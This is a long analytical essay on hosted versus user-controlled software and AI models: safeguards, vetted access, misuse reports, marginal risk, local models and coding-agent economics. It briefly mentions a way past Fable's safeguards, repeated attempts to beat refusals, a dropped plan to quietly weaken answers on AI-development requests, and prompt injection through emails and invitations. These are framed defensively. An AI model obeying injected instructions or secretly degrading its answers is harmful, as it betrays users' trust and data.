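Individual users have the fewest protections. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his young son's swollen genitals because a nurse had asked for pictures before a medical consultation. Google's automated system flagged the photographs as child abuse, and Google closed his account. The system was similar to the checks that Mastodon lacks, and was designed to recognise new images as well as known ones. The police investigated and found that he had committed no crime, but Google refused to restore the account, even after the *New York Times* asked about the case. He lost years of email and photographs, as well as his phone number, which Google also supplied. Copies on his own computer would have saved the photographs, but not the email address and phone number that other people used to reach him.

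## What central control over AI models prevents

This father lost his account because of an automated check meant to protect children. Companies that host AI models use similar checks to prevent misuse of the models. A host can find out who its users are, monitor what they do, change what the model refuses, give some people fuller access than others, and switch the model off. It loses these powers over any copy that people download. The developer of an open-weight model can train it to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the parameters can retrain it to comply.

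### One model, two levels of access

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, so the company can offer it to everyone. Organisations that do useful work in those fields can apply for Mythos.

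If a Claude Fable user asks how an attacker might exploit a flaw in a calendar server and an automated safeguard flags the question, a less capable model answers it. The substitute is usually Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity questions and Opus 5 for biology questions, according to Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*. The server's owner and an attacker get the same weaker answer, because the safeguard can't distinguish between them.

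When Anthropic released the first version of Fable in June, it reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions and sometimes caught harmless requests (Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026)). Even a low rate can affect many innocent people. If the safeguards trigger in 4% of a million sessions, and only 100 of the million are malicious, at least 39,900 of the 40,000 interruptions affect people who meant no harm.

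Vetting is meant to help people who need the full model for their work. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers. A volunteer who maintains open-source software can apply for the lowest tier with a government photo ID, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. The middle tier is for organisations whose staff test security by breaking into systems with permission, and it allows up to 75 users. The highest tier covers tests of systems such as power grids and allows up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews each application for this tier with the US government. Members must normally let Anthropic retain their data, and the company can withdraw their access at its sole discretion if it sees them breaking its policies.

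A host can also correct a safeguard after release. In June 2026, an American government order took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline after a way past Fable's safeguards was discovered. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that when Fable returned in July, a new safeguard blocked that technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic could make this change for every user at once. If people had been running their own copies, those who wanted to misuse the model would have been the least likely to install the new safeguard.

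Refusals still sometimes fail. In OpenAI's tests, its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but someone who can keep trying may eventually succeed. Refusals therefore work much better alongside monitoring that detects repeated attempts. OpenAI applies stricter refusals and wider monitoring to accounts it considers risky.

The power to change a model's answers is dangerous for users because they may not know that anything has changed. In June, Anthropic planned to make Fable 5 less effective at some requests related to developing advanced AI, without telling the people making those requests. It dropped the secrecy within 48 hours after a strongly negative reaction, according to the blogger thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists the revision among its changes. Users could object because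 Anthropic had published the plan, but a less open company could make the same change without disclosing it.

### What the misuse reports document

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish accounts of misuse they have stopped. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says the company had acted against more than 40 networks since February 2024, including scammers, hackers and covert propagandists. OpenAI found that these networks were using AI to carry out familiar schemes faster, and that its models were not giving them new kinds of attack.

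Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes more alarming cases from December 2025 to August 2026. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations and automated most of its work. In another case, criminals used a single stolen credential to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Other cases involved surveillance of dissidents, weapons development and biological misuse. Anthropic concludes that attackers no longer need advanced skills to carry out sophisticated attacks.

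The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes the cyberattacks under the heading "Cheaper attacks, not new ones". This fits OpenAI's earlier finding, but it isn't very reassuring. Criminals will ignore a victim with $1,000 to steal if the fraud takes $5,000 worth of skilled labour, but not if AI cuts the cost to $50.

The only misuse involving Fable or Mythos in Anthropic's report was one case of copying a model's abilities. The safeguards are probably part of the reason. But few organisations had access to Mythos, Fable had been public for less than three months, and attackers may have preferred cheaper models. Anthropic could also report only the misuse it had noticed, and it describes its cases as notable rather than typical.

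Some of the cases show that these controls can act too late. Thieves stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider before they were disrupted, so the disruption protected only future victims. During the same set of crimes, an attacker used a company's stolen AI key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. An identity check on the key's owner would have found a legitimate business. Anthropic's verification programme now requires members to replace such keys at least every seven days, which would cut off a thief within a week unless the thief also stole the new key.

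### Why bans don't measure harm prevented

A company may ban thousands of accounts but stop only a few customers, so the number of bans is a poor measure of harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese AI laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of about 670 per account. If the laboratories had used half as many accounts twice as heavily, the number of bans would have halved but the harm would have been the same.

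A rise in bans could mean more misuse, better detection, or more accounts per attacker. Ban counts also leave out people the safeguards deterred, so very effective safeguards might produce few bans.

Banned users can also switch to other providers. OpenAI's October 2025 report describes a propaganda operation that returned after an earlier ban and apparently used ChatGPT to write instructions for other companies' video models (OpenAI). OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) adds that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work.

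Suppose a provider bans 1,000 scammers, each of whom would have stolen $10,000 that year. If 100 give up and the other 900 lose a tenth of the year while they move to another model, the bans prevent $1.9 million of theft. Multiplying the number of bans by $10,000 would overstate this as $10 million.

To estimate the true figure, companies would have to find out what people did after a ban, which may be possible when they share information. OpenAI began investigating one Cambodian scam operation after a lead from WhatsApp, and passed further information to other companies and the authorities (OpenAI, *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation*, 2026). But companies couldn't track anyone who switched to a model running on their own computer, since no company sees those conversations. For the same reason, we can't use misuse reports to determine whether hosted models are misused less often than downloaded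 ones.

### What the models can do without safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models with their cyber safeguards turned off. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. By December, two OpenAI models had broken into a much better defended one without human help, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Both succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, failed every time.

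*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports a typical cost of $168 with the newer model and $429 with the other. Those prices would deter hardly any serious attackers.

The test exaggerates the danger to a large, well-guarded organisation. No person or AI system was responding to the attack, the network was small, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better start than AISI had intended. The lack of a response matters less when applying the result to a small firm that runs its own server, because nobody there is likely to be watching overnight either.

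The companies that host such models add safeguards to the versions they offer the public. If one of them published the parameters, people could run the model without those safeguards, much as AISI did. Central control therefore keeps a valuable tool from attackers, as long as they cannot get a similar model elsewhere.

### How long does the control last?

One company's restriction on a model can lose much of its effect within weeks if another company has a similar model. Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Mythos Preview in April 2026. By early May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had solved 71.4% of AISI's hardest security exercises, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview, a difference within the margin of error (ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic's Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026)). OpenAI could impose its own controls on GPT-5.5, but Anthropic could no longer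 keep the capability scarce on its own. Less than three months after restricting Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a public model of the same class with safeguards (Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026)).

The lag before an open-weight model catches up matters more, because no host can control the copies. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average. In December 2026 the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, are still some months behind the leading public models. They are further behind the most capable models in existence, because the leading companies have stronger unreleased models. The lag may also be longer or shorter than average in the few abilities that matter most for catastrophic misuse.

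Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, is one way to shorten the lag. Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Reuters reported in November that an unnamed American official considered this the main reason Chinese developers had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with those developers called it one factor among several.

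This disagreement affects how much stricter account checks would help. If distillation is the main reason, hosting a model for the public helps to produce an uncontrolled rival, and stricter checks could lengthen the lag. Honest users would lose some privacy and convenience, but defenders would have more time. If Chinese developers would have caught up anyway, the checks would give defenders much less extra time.

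Control also becomes harder if training no longer needs one large data centre. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish distributed training, where a developer spreads the work over several computing clusters, from decentralised training, where a community contributes the computers. Newer methods require less communication between machines, which makes both more practical.

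Either could make a training run harder for governments to detect or shut down, and a developer might split a run so that no single cluster attracts attention. Kryś and colleagues still think export controls on hardware are useful. They also think decentralised training could spread power more widely and let people contribute to a model without giving up private data. But when a community trains a model and shares its parameters, there is no host to check accounts, and a government has nobody to send a letter like the one Anthropic received.

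### Harm beyond what people can already do

How much harm a restriction prevents depends on what attackers would use instead. The marginal risk of releasing a model is the harm it adds beyond what people can already do with search engines, ordinary software and existing models. If a group has a 2.0% chance of carrying out an attack with existing tools and a 2.3% chance with the new model, the marginal risk is 0.3 percentage points. Restricting the model could reduce the group's chance of success by at most that amount, not by the full 2.3 points.

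When Fable's safeguards flag a question, the user still gets an answer from Opus 4.8, which CyberScoop describes as having impressive though not unique cybersecurity abilities. Opus 4.8's documentation rated it "generally much less capable than Mythos Preview". The safeguards therefore withhold only the stronger model's extra capability. Withholding that would do very little to stop an attacker who could download a model as good as Mythos.

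People who favour open release often use marginal risk to argue that one more model changes little. This is a good argument when an equally capable model is already available, but it can mislead when one developer after another uses it. If ten open-weight models each raised the yearly chance of a disaster by 0.1 percentage points over the one before, every developer could truthfully say that its release added little, but together they would have added a full percentage point.

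Marginal risk also depends on how soon an equivalent open-weight model arrives. If a model would cause an extra $400 million of damage a year without safeguards, and an open-weight equivalent arrives three months later, restricting the first model prevents about $100 million of damage. It may prevent more if defenders use the three months well. Even a short delay could be very valuable for a weapon that could kill millions. But someone who fears Bostrom's vulnerable world would need either permanent control or a defence that is ready when the control ends.

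Most assistants don't raise this problem. A small open-weight model that reads invitations and suggests meeting times gives a criminal almost nothing new, so the case for hosting the most dangerous models centrally is hardly a reason to keep this one off people's laptops. The problem will arise if models small enough for a laptop gain the abilities that only the largest have today.

### Does a head start help defenders?

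Anthropic's Project Glasswing lets organisations that secure important software use its Mythos models before attackers have anything similar. The project began in April 2026 with about 50 organisations and later grew to 150, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives 100 New Organizations Access to Mythos*. This is a fairly pure form of differential technology development, since the same model reaches defenders first.

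Infosecurity Magazine's November figures imply that only about 4% of the publicly listed flaws that Anthropic's AI had found had a recorded fix. If all 217 fixes date from the seven months after Glasswing began, maintainers completed about 31 a month, and at that rate they would need 13 years to fix the other 4,866. The true rate is probably higher, since the list may be missing some fixes and AI is getting better at writing them. Still, at anything like this pace, a head start of a few months is much too short for maintainers to fix the remaining flaws.

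These figures count against open release for now. An open model would help many more people find flaws, but maintainers already have more reports than they can handle, and an attacker needs only one unfixed flaw. If a Mythos-class model were published tomorrow, attackers could use it immediately, while many defenders would have even more flaws waiting to be fixed.

A supporter of open release could reply that maintainers can also use a strong model to check reports, write patches and test them. Restricted programmes tend to begin with large organisations, while much of the unfinished work falls on volunteers. This argument has some merit. The list of flaws shows how slowly fixes arrived under restricted access, but nobody has tested how quickly they would have arrived if everyone had had the model.

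Anthropic has since tried to reach more defenders without giving them the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes tools that run Mythos in the background and hand over only specific results, such as a suggested patch, so users can't ask the model for an attack. Anthropic also set aside $35 million in credits for securing open-source software, including patching it. This seems to address the bottleneck better than another search for flaws would, but the credits pay for AI, and volunteers still have to find time to review what it produces.

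A restricted programme also leaves one company, sometimes with one government, to decide who counts as a defender. A hospital in a country on bad terms with the United States may need the model as much as an American hospital does, but wait much longer for it. Open release would give both hospitals access at the same time, but it would also give access to their attackers.

### User-controlled programs with hosted models

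Someone who wants control over their diary can keep a local-first calendar on their laptop and let its assistant send difficult questions to a hosted model, so they don't have to run a powerful model at home. The provider controls the model, where most of the danger of catastrophic misuse lies, and the user controls the stored data, the calendar program and the choice of provider. The table compares this mixture with the two purer designs.

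| | Everything hosted | Local-first calendar, hosted model | Local-first calendar, open-weight model on the laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main copy of the diary | Provider | User | User |
| What the provider can read | The whole diary, unless the design prevents it | Whatever the assistant sends | Nothing |
| Who can update the safeguards | Provider, for everyone | Provider, for everyone | User |
| What the user loses if the provider closes the account | Diary and assistant | Assistant, until the user connects another | Nothing |

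The mixture also keeps some protections against ordinary attacks. If a provider sees the same malicious invitation reaching thousands of assistants, it can adjust its model for all of them within hours. But a flaw in the shared model could also make all the calendars that use it fail at once.

Loss of privacy is the largest remaining drawback. By default, Anthropic keeps what people send to its Fable models for 30 days to monitor safety. In *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, the consultancy Forrester warns business customers that "safety monitoring" and "potential government visibility" are now "adjacent concepts". A calendar that sends the whole diary with every question gives up much of the privacy that local storage was supposed to protect. A better design would send only the free times on the relevant days and let a small model on the laptop handle easy questions.

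Anthropic is preparing a system that may reduce this drawback for organisations. Its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards would run automated monitoring on conversations stored in the customer's own infrastructure, so Anthropic would not need to keep a copy. The system was not yet available when Fable 5.2 came out, and individuals are unlikely to be among its first users. If it works, it would show that a provider can watch for misuse without storing everyone's conversations centrally.

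Vetted access creates a different store of personal data. When Anthropic verifies people, the company Persona collects and holds their identity documents and selfies, and Anthropic can look at them when it needs to, for example to review an appeal (Anthropic). Someone who runs their own calendar software to stay out of central databases might therefore have to add their passport to one to get the full model. Few people need that level of access for everyday tasks such as booking a dentist appointment, so it makes sense to limit these checks to the riskiest uses.

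The provider also keeps some influence over the agent. The user can write its instructions and decide which actions it may take, but the provider trained the model that interprets them. If that training made the model slightly more likely to choose restaurants that pay the provider, the user might not be able to tell from the instructions. The user's best protection is a calendar that can put the same question to models from different companies and compare the answers.

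## Whether AI is making user-controlled software more common

Until recently, an organisation that wanted a calendar like that and couldn't buy one had to pay programmers to write it. Coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and correct programs, have made writing software far cheaper. If people use them to replace hosted products on a large scale, user-controlled software will spread without help from funders. So far people are building many more programs, but there is little sign that they are buying less software.

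### The cost of a home-made calendar

*The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) compares what a tool costs to buy and to build over the same period. A buyer pays the price plus the costs of connecting the tool to other systems, administering it and being locked in. A builder pays to write the program, check it, move the old data into it, host it and maintain it. The builder also bears the expected cost of failure, which is the chance of a failure multiplied by the damage it would do. The comparison also adjusts for things that are hard to price, such as convenience, control and trust.

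Suppose ten colleagues need a shared calendar with room booking for three years. The figures below are illustrative.

| Buying | Cost | Building | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price, ten people at $8 a month | $2,880 | Writing the program | $300 |
| Connecting it to email | $300 | Checking it | $900 |
| Administration | $600 | Moving the old bookings | $200 |
| Being locked in | $400 | Hosting at $5 a month | $180 |
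| | | Maintenance, an hour a month at $50 | $1,800 |
| | | Expected failure, a 10% chance of losing $5,000 | $500 |
| Total | $4,180 | Total | $3,880 |

Building is $300 cheaper than buying. If writing the program had cost $10,000, as it might have before coding agents, buying would have been the obvious choice. But writing the program is now less than a tenth of the cost of building, so better agents can't save the team much more unless they also reduce the time people spend on checking and maintenance. If maintenance takes two hours a month instead of one, building costs $1,500 more than buying.

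*When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (Schieferdecker, 2026) cites an analysis of about 304,000 AI-written changes to public software projects. For every AI tool in the analysis, more than 15% of the changes introduced at least one problem, and about a quarter of the problems tracked were still in the latest version of the code. Most of the problems were untidy code, which makes later changes harder, rather than outright errors. In a test where models build web applications from short descriptions, the leading model's applications passed about 92% of the checks, so somebody still has to spend time finding the remaining faults.

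Group size also matters, because subscription costs rise with the number of users and most building costs don't. With these figures, building becomes cheaper than subscribing at nine people. A household would lose money by building, unless somebody enjoys the work. Mike Masnick, who runs the technology site Techdirt, had an agent build a video conferencing system on a Saturday he mostly spent putting up a fence (*AI Might Be Our Best Shot At Taking Back The Open Web*). He has since used the system for staff meetings.

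A team may also build when it should buy because it underestimates the risk. If the true chance of failure in the example is 20%, buying is $200 cheaper, but a team that believes its program is sound will build anyway. Schieferdecker describes an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to think it was secure. Assistants have improved much since then, but an owner who can't read code still has trouble telling a secure program from an insecure one.

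The comparison includes only the builder's own costs. If an attacker uses the team's neglected server to reach other organisations, those organisations bear the losses. If the team's unusual program survives an attack that brings down everyone else's, other people may benefit. So whether building saves the team money doesn't show whether it makes anyone safer.

### More programs, but not fewer purchases

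Malo and colleagues gather evidence on each step by which better coding agents could lower software sales. The evidence for change is strong for the early steps and weak for the later ones.

Agents have become more capable. Since 2023, the length of software task that the leading agents can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need, has doubled about every 129 days. That is roughly a sevenfold increase each year. A model released in April 2026 reached about 17 hours, but only about three hours at an 80% success rate, and most people would want a calendar to be more reliable than that. The measurements stop with that model, so they miss the stronger agents released since. They also come from benchmark tasks that end when the agent finishes, whereas a calendar has to keep working for years.

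People are also writing much more software. Malo and colleagues chose twelve commercial products, including Photoshop, Notion and Grammarly, searched for open-source projects that might replace them, and found 575. This is an upper limit, because they matched some projects to products partly by keywords. Only 45 met a stricter rule requiring the project to name the product it replaces. Two-thirds of the 575 existed before coding agents arrived in February 2025, so most customers probably kept paying for reasons other than a lack of alternatives.

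A new program is also not necessarily usable. The Craft suite is an open-source attempt to reproduce twelve major applications, including Photoshop, Word and AutoCAD. Its contributors and their agents produced more than 2.6 million lines of code in 12 days, but the typical application is only about 50% ready for real work, according to the project's own plans.

Use of the alternatives varies a lot. Malo and colleagues counted installations through Homebrew, which some Mac users use to install programs. AppFlowy, an open-source alternative to Notion, had only 2.4% as many installations as Notion. Bruno, an alternative to the developer tool Postman, had 54% as many as Postman, but Postman's installations had more than doubled since 2019. Homebrew's users are mostly technical, and an installation doesn't show that anyone kept using the program or cancelled a subscription.

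The best evidence of changed buying comes from McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), in which 32% of respondents said their organisation had turned down at least one software product or feature because coding agents let it make its own version. The share was 41% in technology companies and 17% in the public and social sector. McKinsey put this question only to people whose organisations already used AI regularly, so the share among all organisations is probably lower. An organisation that skipped one small subscription but signed ten large contracts would still count towards the 32%. McKinsey also didn't ask whether the home-made tools worked or how long they lasted.

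National figures show no such shift. Packaged software that companies bought rose from 46.3% of American software investment in 2022 to 49.6% in 2025, while software they wrote for themselves fell from 14.0% to 13.3%. However, statisticians value in-house software by what companies pay their developers, so the figure doesn't change if the same staff write twice as many programs. The series also ends in 2025, several months before the McKinsey survey.

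These findings are compatible if most new programs do jobs that nobody was paying a vendor to do. A 2026 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, supports this. Among about 13,300 developers who build software in-house, 77% said they wrote small scripts and only 18.6% said they were replacing paid vendors.

Software purchases may still fall later, possibly quickly, but the collapse in Stack Overflow's use is a poor guide to how quickly. Programmers asked about 113,000 questions a month on the site in 2022 and 986 in September 2026. They could switch to a chatbot without any preparation, whereas replacing a payroll system means moving years of records.

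Even a large fall in software purchases wouldn't prove that users had gained control. Malo and colleagues found no new alternatives to QuillBot, a paraphrasing service, possibly because a general AI assistant can do the same job. A customer who drops QuillBot for a hosted assistant buys one fewer product but depends more on a large central provider. An in-house tool may also run on a cloud company's servers, and the employees who use it may have no more say over it than they had over the product it replaced.

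### Owning a program without the means to change it

Schieferdecker distinguishes three ways in which an organisation can become dependent on a supplier. In system lock-in, its programs work only on one platform. In infrastructure lock-in, it can't easily leave the company that runs its servers. The third, software production lock-in, affects its ability to make and change programs. This arises when an organisation fits its working methods, tests, stored knowledge and staff skills to one company's AI model or development platform, and would have to rebuild them to move to another.

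A person can therefore own a program completely and still depend on a company to change it. Masnick's task manager runs on his own machine, and a few times a week he improves it by telling a coding agent what he wants. If the agent's provider closed his account, the task manager would keep working. But an owner who can't program couldn't change their software until they found another agent. That would be a minor nuisance with a calendar they change twice a year, but it would be serious if they had just learned of a security flaw.

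The dependence is deeper when no person understands the code. Nobody could have read the Craft suite's 2.6 million lines as they were written, so whoever maintains it will probably need an agent. Any capable agent could in principle do this work, so the danger depends on how many suppliers there are. In September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code accounted for 87% of the public code changes on GitHub that credited an AI tool. Many developers don't credit the tool they used, so Claude Code's share of all AI-written code could be quite different.

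Suppliers can also change their prices after customers come to rely on them. Alex Ellis, who runs a small software company, recalls in *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool* (2026) that GitHub's Copilot once gave users 1,500 requests for $39 a month. GitHub then began charging everyone by the amount of text the model processes, and many users were angry because the old price had hidden the true cost.

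Masnick responds to the objection that using OpenAI to escape from Meta is "just switching landlords" by arguing that paying customers of AI companies generally keep control of their data, and that open-weight models will make the large companies less necessary. Davis (2026), in *Will the AI revolution be democratized?*, is also hopeful, but notes that people who build their own tools still need something like Claude Code, whose maker has investment deals and cloud contracts with Google and Amazon. Davis points to Apertus, a fully open model from Swiss research institutions, as part of a public alternative. Such a model would protect people who build their own tools only if it wrote code well enough to replace the commercial agents.

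Switching between coding agents is currently easier than one might expect given how few companies supply them. People give these agents instructions in ordinary text files, and GitHub has more than a million public files named AGENTS.md, a name not tied to any one company's agent. A team that keeps its instructions and tests in such files can give them to a different agent. Switching is much harder if the team's tests and the history of its decisions are stored on one company's platform, even though the team owns all the code.

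### Buterin's attempt to do without a provider

Buterin, who argues for d/acc, has tried to escape this dependence by running the AI himself. *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* describes how he kept his files, tools and, as far as he could, AI models on his own machines. He mostly used Qwen3.5:35B, an open-weight model with 35 billion parameters, and also tried one with 122 billion. The table gives their speeds in tokens per second. Buterin found anything below 50 too annoying to be worth using.

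| Machine | 35 billion parameters | 122 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop with an NVIDIA 5090 graphics card, 24 GB | 90 | Would not run |
| Laptop with an AMD Ryzen AI Max Pro, 128 GB | 51 | 18 |
| DGX Spark, a small desktop machine, 128 GB | 60 | 22 |

For people who can't afford such a laptop, he suggests that a group of friends buy one computer and share it.

Buterin considers most local AI software careless about security, and OpenClaw's flaws support his view. He runs his own agent mainly in a sandbox, where it can see only one folder and anything else he chooses to add. A small program he wrote controls the agent's access to his email and Signal accounts. The agent can read messages and send them to Buterin himself, but he must approve any message to someone else. If a stranger's email contains hidden instructions for the agent to forward his private correspondence, he has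 a chance to notice and refuse.

In one test, he asked the agent to send a scam email. The model refused the first time, and the second time it advised him to reconsider. He keeps the approval step anyway, because a cleverer attack might fool the model. He argues that people and models tend to make different mistakes, so requiring both to agree should be much safer than relying on either alone.

The approval step works only if the person reads what they approve. Someone whose assistant arranges meetings for ten colleagues might face dozens of requests a day and soon start approving them without reading. Private information could also leak without passing through the approval step, for example if an agent that can read private messages and search the web includes a secret in a search query. Buterin suggests that only agents without internet access should see private messages, but only as a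 possible extension to the system he describes.

The local model wrote simple programs, such as a flashcard application and a game of Snake, at the first attempt. When he asked for a cryptographic function in Vyper, a language for programs that run on Ethereum, it kept making mistakes it couldn't fix. He tried writing the code by hand, gave up and sent the problem to Claude, which solved it on the first try. He concluded that laptops could handle limited jobs such as transcription, translation and summarising, but couldn't run an agent that keeps improving code by itself.

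One of the best-known supporters of decentralisation controlled nearly every part of his system, but still relied on a central provider for difficult programming. His experience shows what a skilled person could do in April 2026, but it isn't evidence that other people will follow, since he wrote some of the software himself, uses an unusual operating system, and warns readers not to assume that his methods are secure.

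### Local models by the end of 2026

Hardware like Buterin's can now do more. Meswani (2026), in *Bring Agentic Coding On-Device with Foundry Local*, describes how Microsoft compressed the newer open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B to about 18 GB. The compressed model fits on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory, the same amount as in Buterin's NVIDIA laptop, and works offline as a coding agent. Edge0 (2026) released an open model with 145 billion parameters that produces more than 80 tokens per second on a suitable laptop and needs at most 29 GB of memory. That is about four times as fast as the somewhat smaller model on Buterin's machines. The two models differ in design, so software explains only part of the difference in speed, but a model of this size can now run fast enough to meet his standard.

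A fast model can still be unreliable. Ellis bought a professional graphics card to run open-weight models for his company, and it paid for itself within two or three months. But he wrote in June that he couldn't trust the models unsupervised, because they sometimes repeated themselves endlessly or made things up. These faults were worst when he compressed a model enough to fit on a consumer card. Microsoft's method also requires this compression, but Microsoft uses a later version of the model, which may do better.

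Close benchmark scores can hide such problems. Ellis quotes a score of 77.2% for a small local Qwen model on a common programming test, against 88.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, a hosted model, which means the local model fails twice as often. If a job had ten steps, each as hard as a test question and each failing independently, the local model would complete the whole job about 8% of the time and the hosted one about 30%. The test also uses only Python problems, while Ellis's company writes a very different kind of software. The analysis *How far behind are open models?* concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two.

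Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that a gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best ones from 6 to 12 months earlier, though it warned that the real delay might be somewhat longer. This delay soon stops mattering for a calendar, because booking a room will be no harder next year than it is now. Once a hosted model can write a good calendar program, a model on a home computer should be able to do the same a year or two later. The delay keeps mattering for security because attackers improve too. Someone who runs their own calendar has to fend off people who may be using the best model they can get, and a local model that is a year behind may miss flaws that the attackers' model finds.

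The strongest open-weight models are much better than those that fit on a laptop. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's models so profitable. Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, forecasts that a model as capable as the slightly older GLM 5.2 will fit on a single consumer graphics card in roughly 18 months. For now, the newsletter *Conversations-32* estimates that the hardware to run something comparable to the best hosted models at home costs about $250,000, against $2,400 a year for a top subscription. The estimate is rough, but it would have to be off by a factor of about 20 for the two to cost the same over five years.

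An open-weight model can protect users who never run it themselves. Several companies can host the same model, so a customer who dislikes one host's prices or privacy rules can move to another and keep the model that their tools and habits depend on. This removes much of the production lock-in for a tiny fraction of $250,000, but the host can still see whatever the customer sends.

Falling costs help hosted models as well as local ones. On one coding benchmark, the lowest cost of solving at least 60% of the problems fell from $186.50 in December 2024 to $4.80 eight months later, according to Malo and colleagues. When hosted AI is this cheap, only very heavy users have a financial reason to run a model at home. Some such users exist, since about 20% of McKinsey's respondents said that running costs had limited their organisation's use of AI. Most other people who choose local models will do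 so for privacy or control, and Buterin's experience suggests that they will have to accept worse results on hard problems.

### What the market will leave out

Funders of decentralised software should avoid paying for what would appear anyway. Companies already compete to supply coding agents and open-weight models, and Microsoft is helping people run those models on their own machines. There are also plenty of new programs. A grant for another open-source alternative to Notion would probably achieve little, because AppFlowy already exists and few people install it.

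Checking code is a better candidate. Schieferdecker expects it to become the bottleneck if agents write code faster than people can establish that the code is correct and secure. Funders could pay for public tests for common kinds of program. For a calendar, the tests might book one room from two offline laptops, move a meeting across the date when the clocks change, and send an invitation with hidden instructions for the AI assistant. Anyone with a home-made calendar could run these tests, but it would be hard to charge for them, so companies have little reason to write them.

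Shared tests can also make thousands of different calendar programs safer without making them alike, which preserves some of the diversity that protects against common-cause failures. They reduce production lock-in too, because an owner who switches to another coding agent can check whether its changes broke anything. Someone would have to keep adding tests, since an agent can learn to pass a fixed set without making a sound program.

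Maintenance is harder to pay for than a first version. A vendor can fund repairs from subscriptions, but a free program has no such income. Among the 45 alternatives that passed the narrower rule, those from before ChatGPT had a median of 167 contributors, and the newer ones had a median of four. The older projects have had more time to recruit, so the difference doesn't prove that the new ones will be abandoned. But Malo and colleagues also cite a theoretical model by Koren and colleagues, which predicts that maintainers will get less feedback and less reward as people come to use open-source code through AI. Paying maintainers of components that many home-made programs share would probably do more good than paying for new applications.

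Companies will supply some of the secure defaults. Ellis's firm sells sandboxes for AI agents, and businesses that must protect customer data have good reason to buy them. A person installing an assistant at home is more likely to choose whatever works immediately. Funders could pay somebody to turn Buterin's precautions into an ordinary installer, with the sandbox and the approval step on by default. The hardest part is probably making these convenient enough that people don't switch them off.

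Private access to hosted models would help people who, like Buterin, need a stronger model than they can run themselves. He proposes a way to pay for requests without revealing who sent them or whether two came from the same person. Other proposals would hide where a request came from, or run the model on hardware designed to stop its operator from reading the conversation. Buterin admits that people break such hardware "all the time", but thinks it still greatly reduces how much private data leaks.

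Providers have a legitimate reason to resist the payment scheme, as well as a commercial one. If they can't tell that fifty requests came from one person, they can't notice that person trying fifty versions of the same attack. Buterin's scheme includes penalties for abusive requests, but someone could avoid them by dividing a harmful project into requests that each look innocent. That risk may be acceptable for a model that mostly rewrites emails, but not for one that can break into a company's network.

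Another of his ideas avoids this conflict. A model small enough for an ordinary laptop could run on the user's own computer and remove names and other private details from a question before sending it to the hosted model. The provider could still link the user's requests and watch for misuse, but it would learn much less about the user's life. Any program could offer this without the provider's cooperation. Funders could start by testing how often such a model misses private details.

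## Whether decentralised systems stay decentralised, and what access rules change

Tools like these protect people only while people remain free to use them. Email, Mastodon and Ethereum all began with many independent operators, but some layers of each have since drifted towards a few. How much harm this does depends a good deal on whether users can still leave.

### How control drifts back

Small operators pay more per user. Suppose a social network server for five people costs $20 a month to host and takes four hours of an administrator's time each month at $50 an hour, which comes to $44 per person. If a server for 500 people costs $100 a month to host and takes eight hours, it comes to $1 per person.

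Email puts small servers at another disadvantage. Because so much email is spam, receiving servers filter each message partly by the record of the server that sent it. A new server with ten users has no record, so some of its legitimate messages land in junk folders. Some of those users then move to Google or Microsoft. Spammers make up a larger share of the small servers that remain, which strengthens the case for filtering mail from small servers more strictly. Large hosts can also set rules for everyone else, a power small hosts lack. One sensible example is Google's requirement, in force since February 2024, that anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail users prove in set ways where the messages come from.

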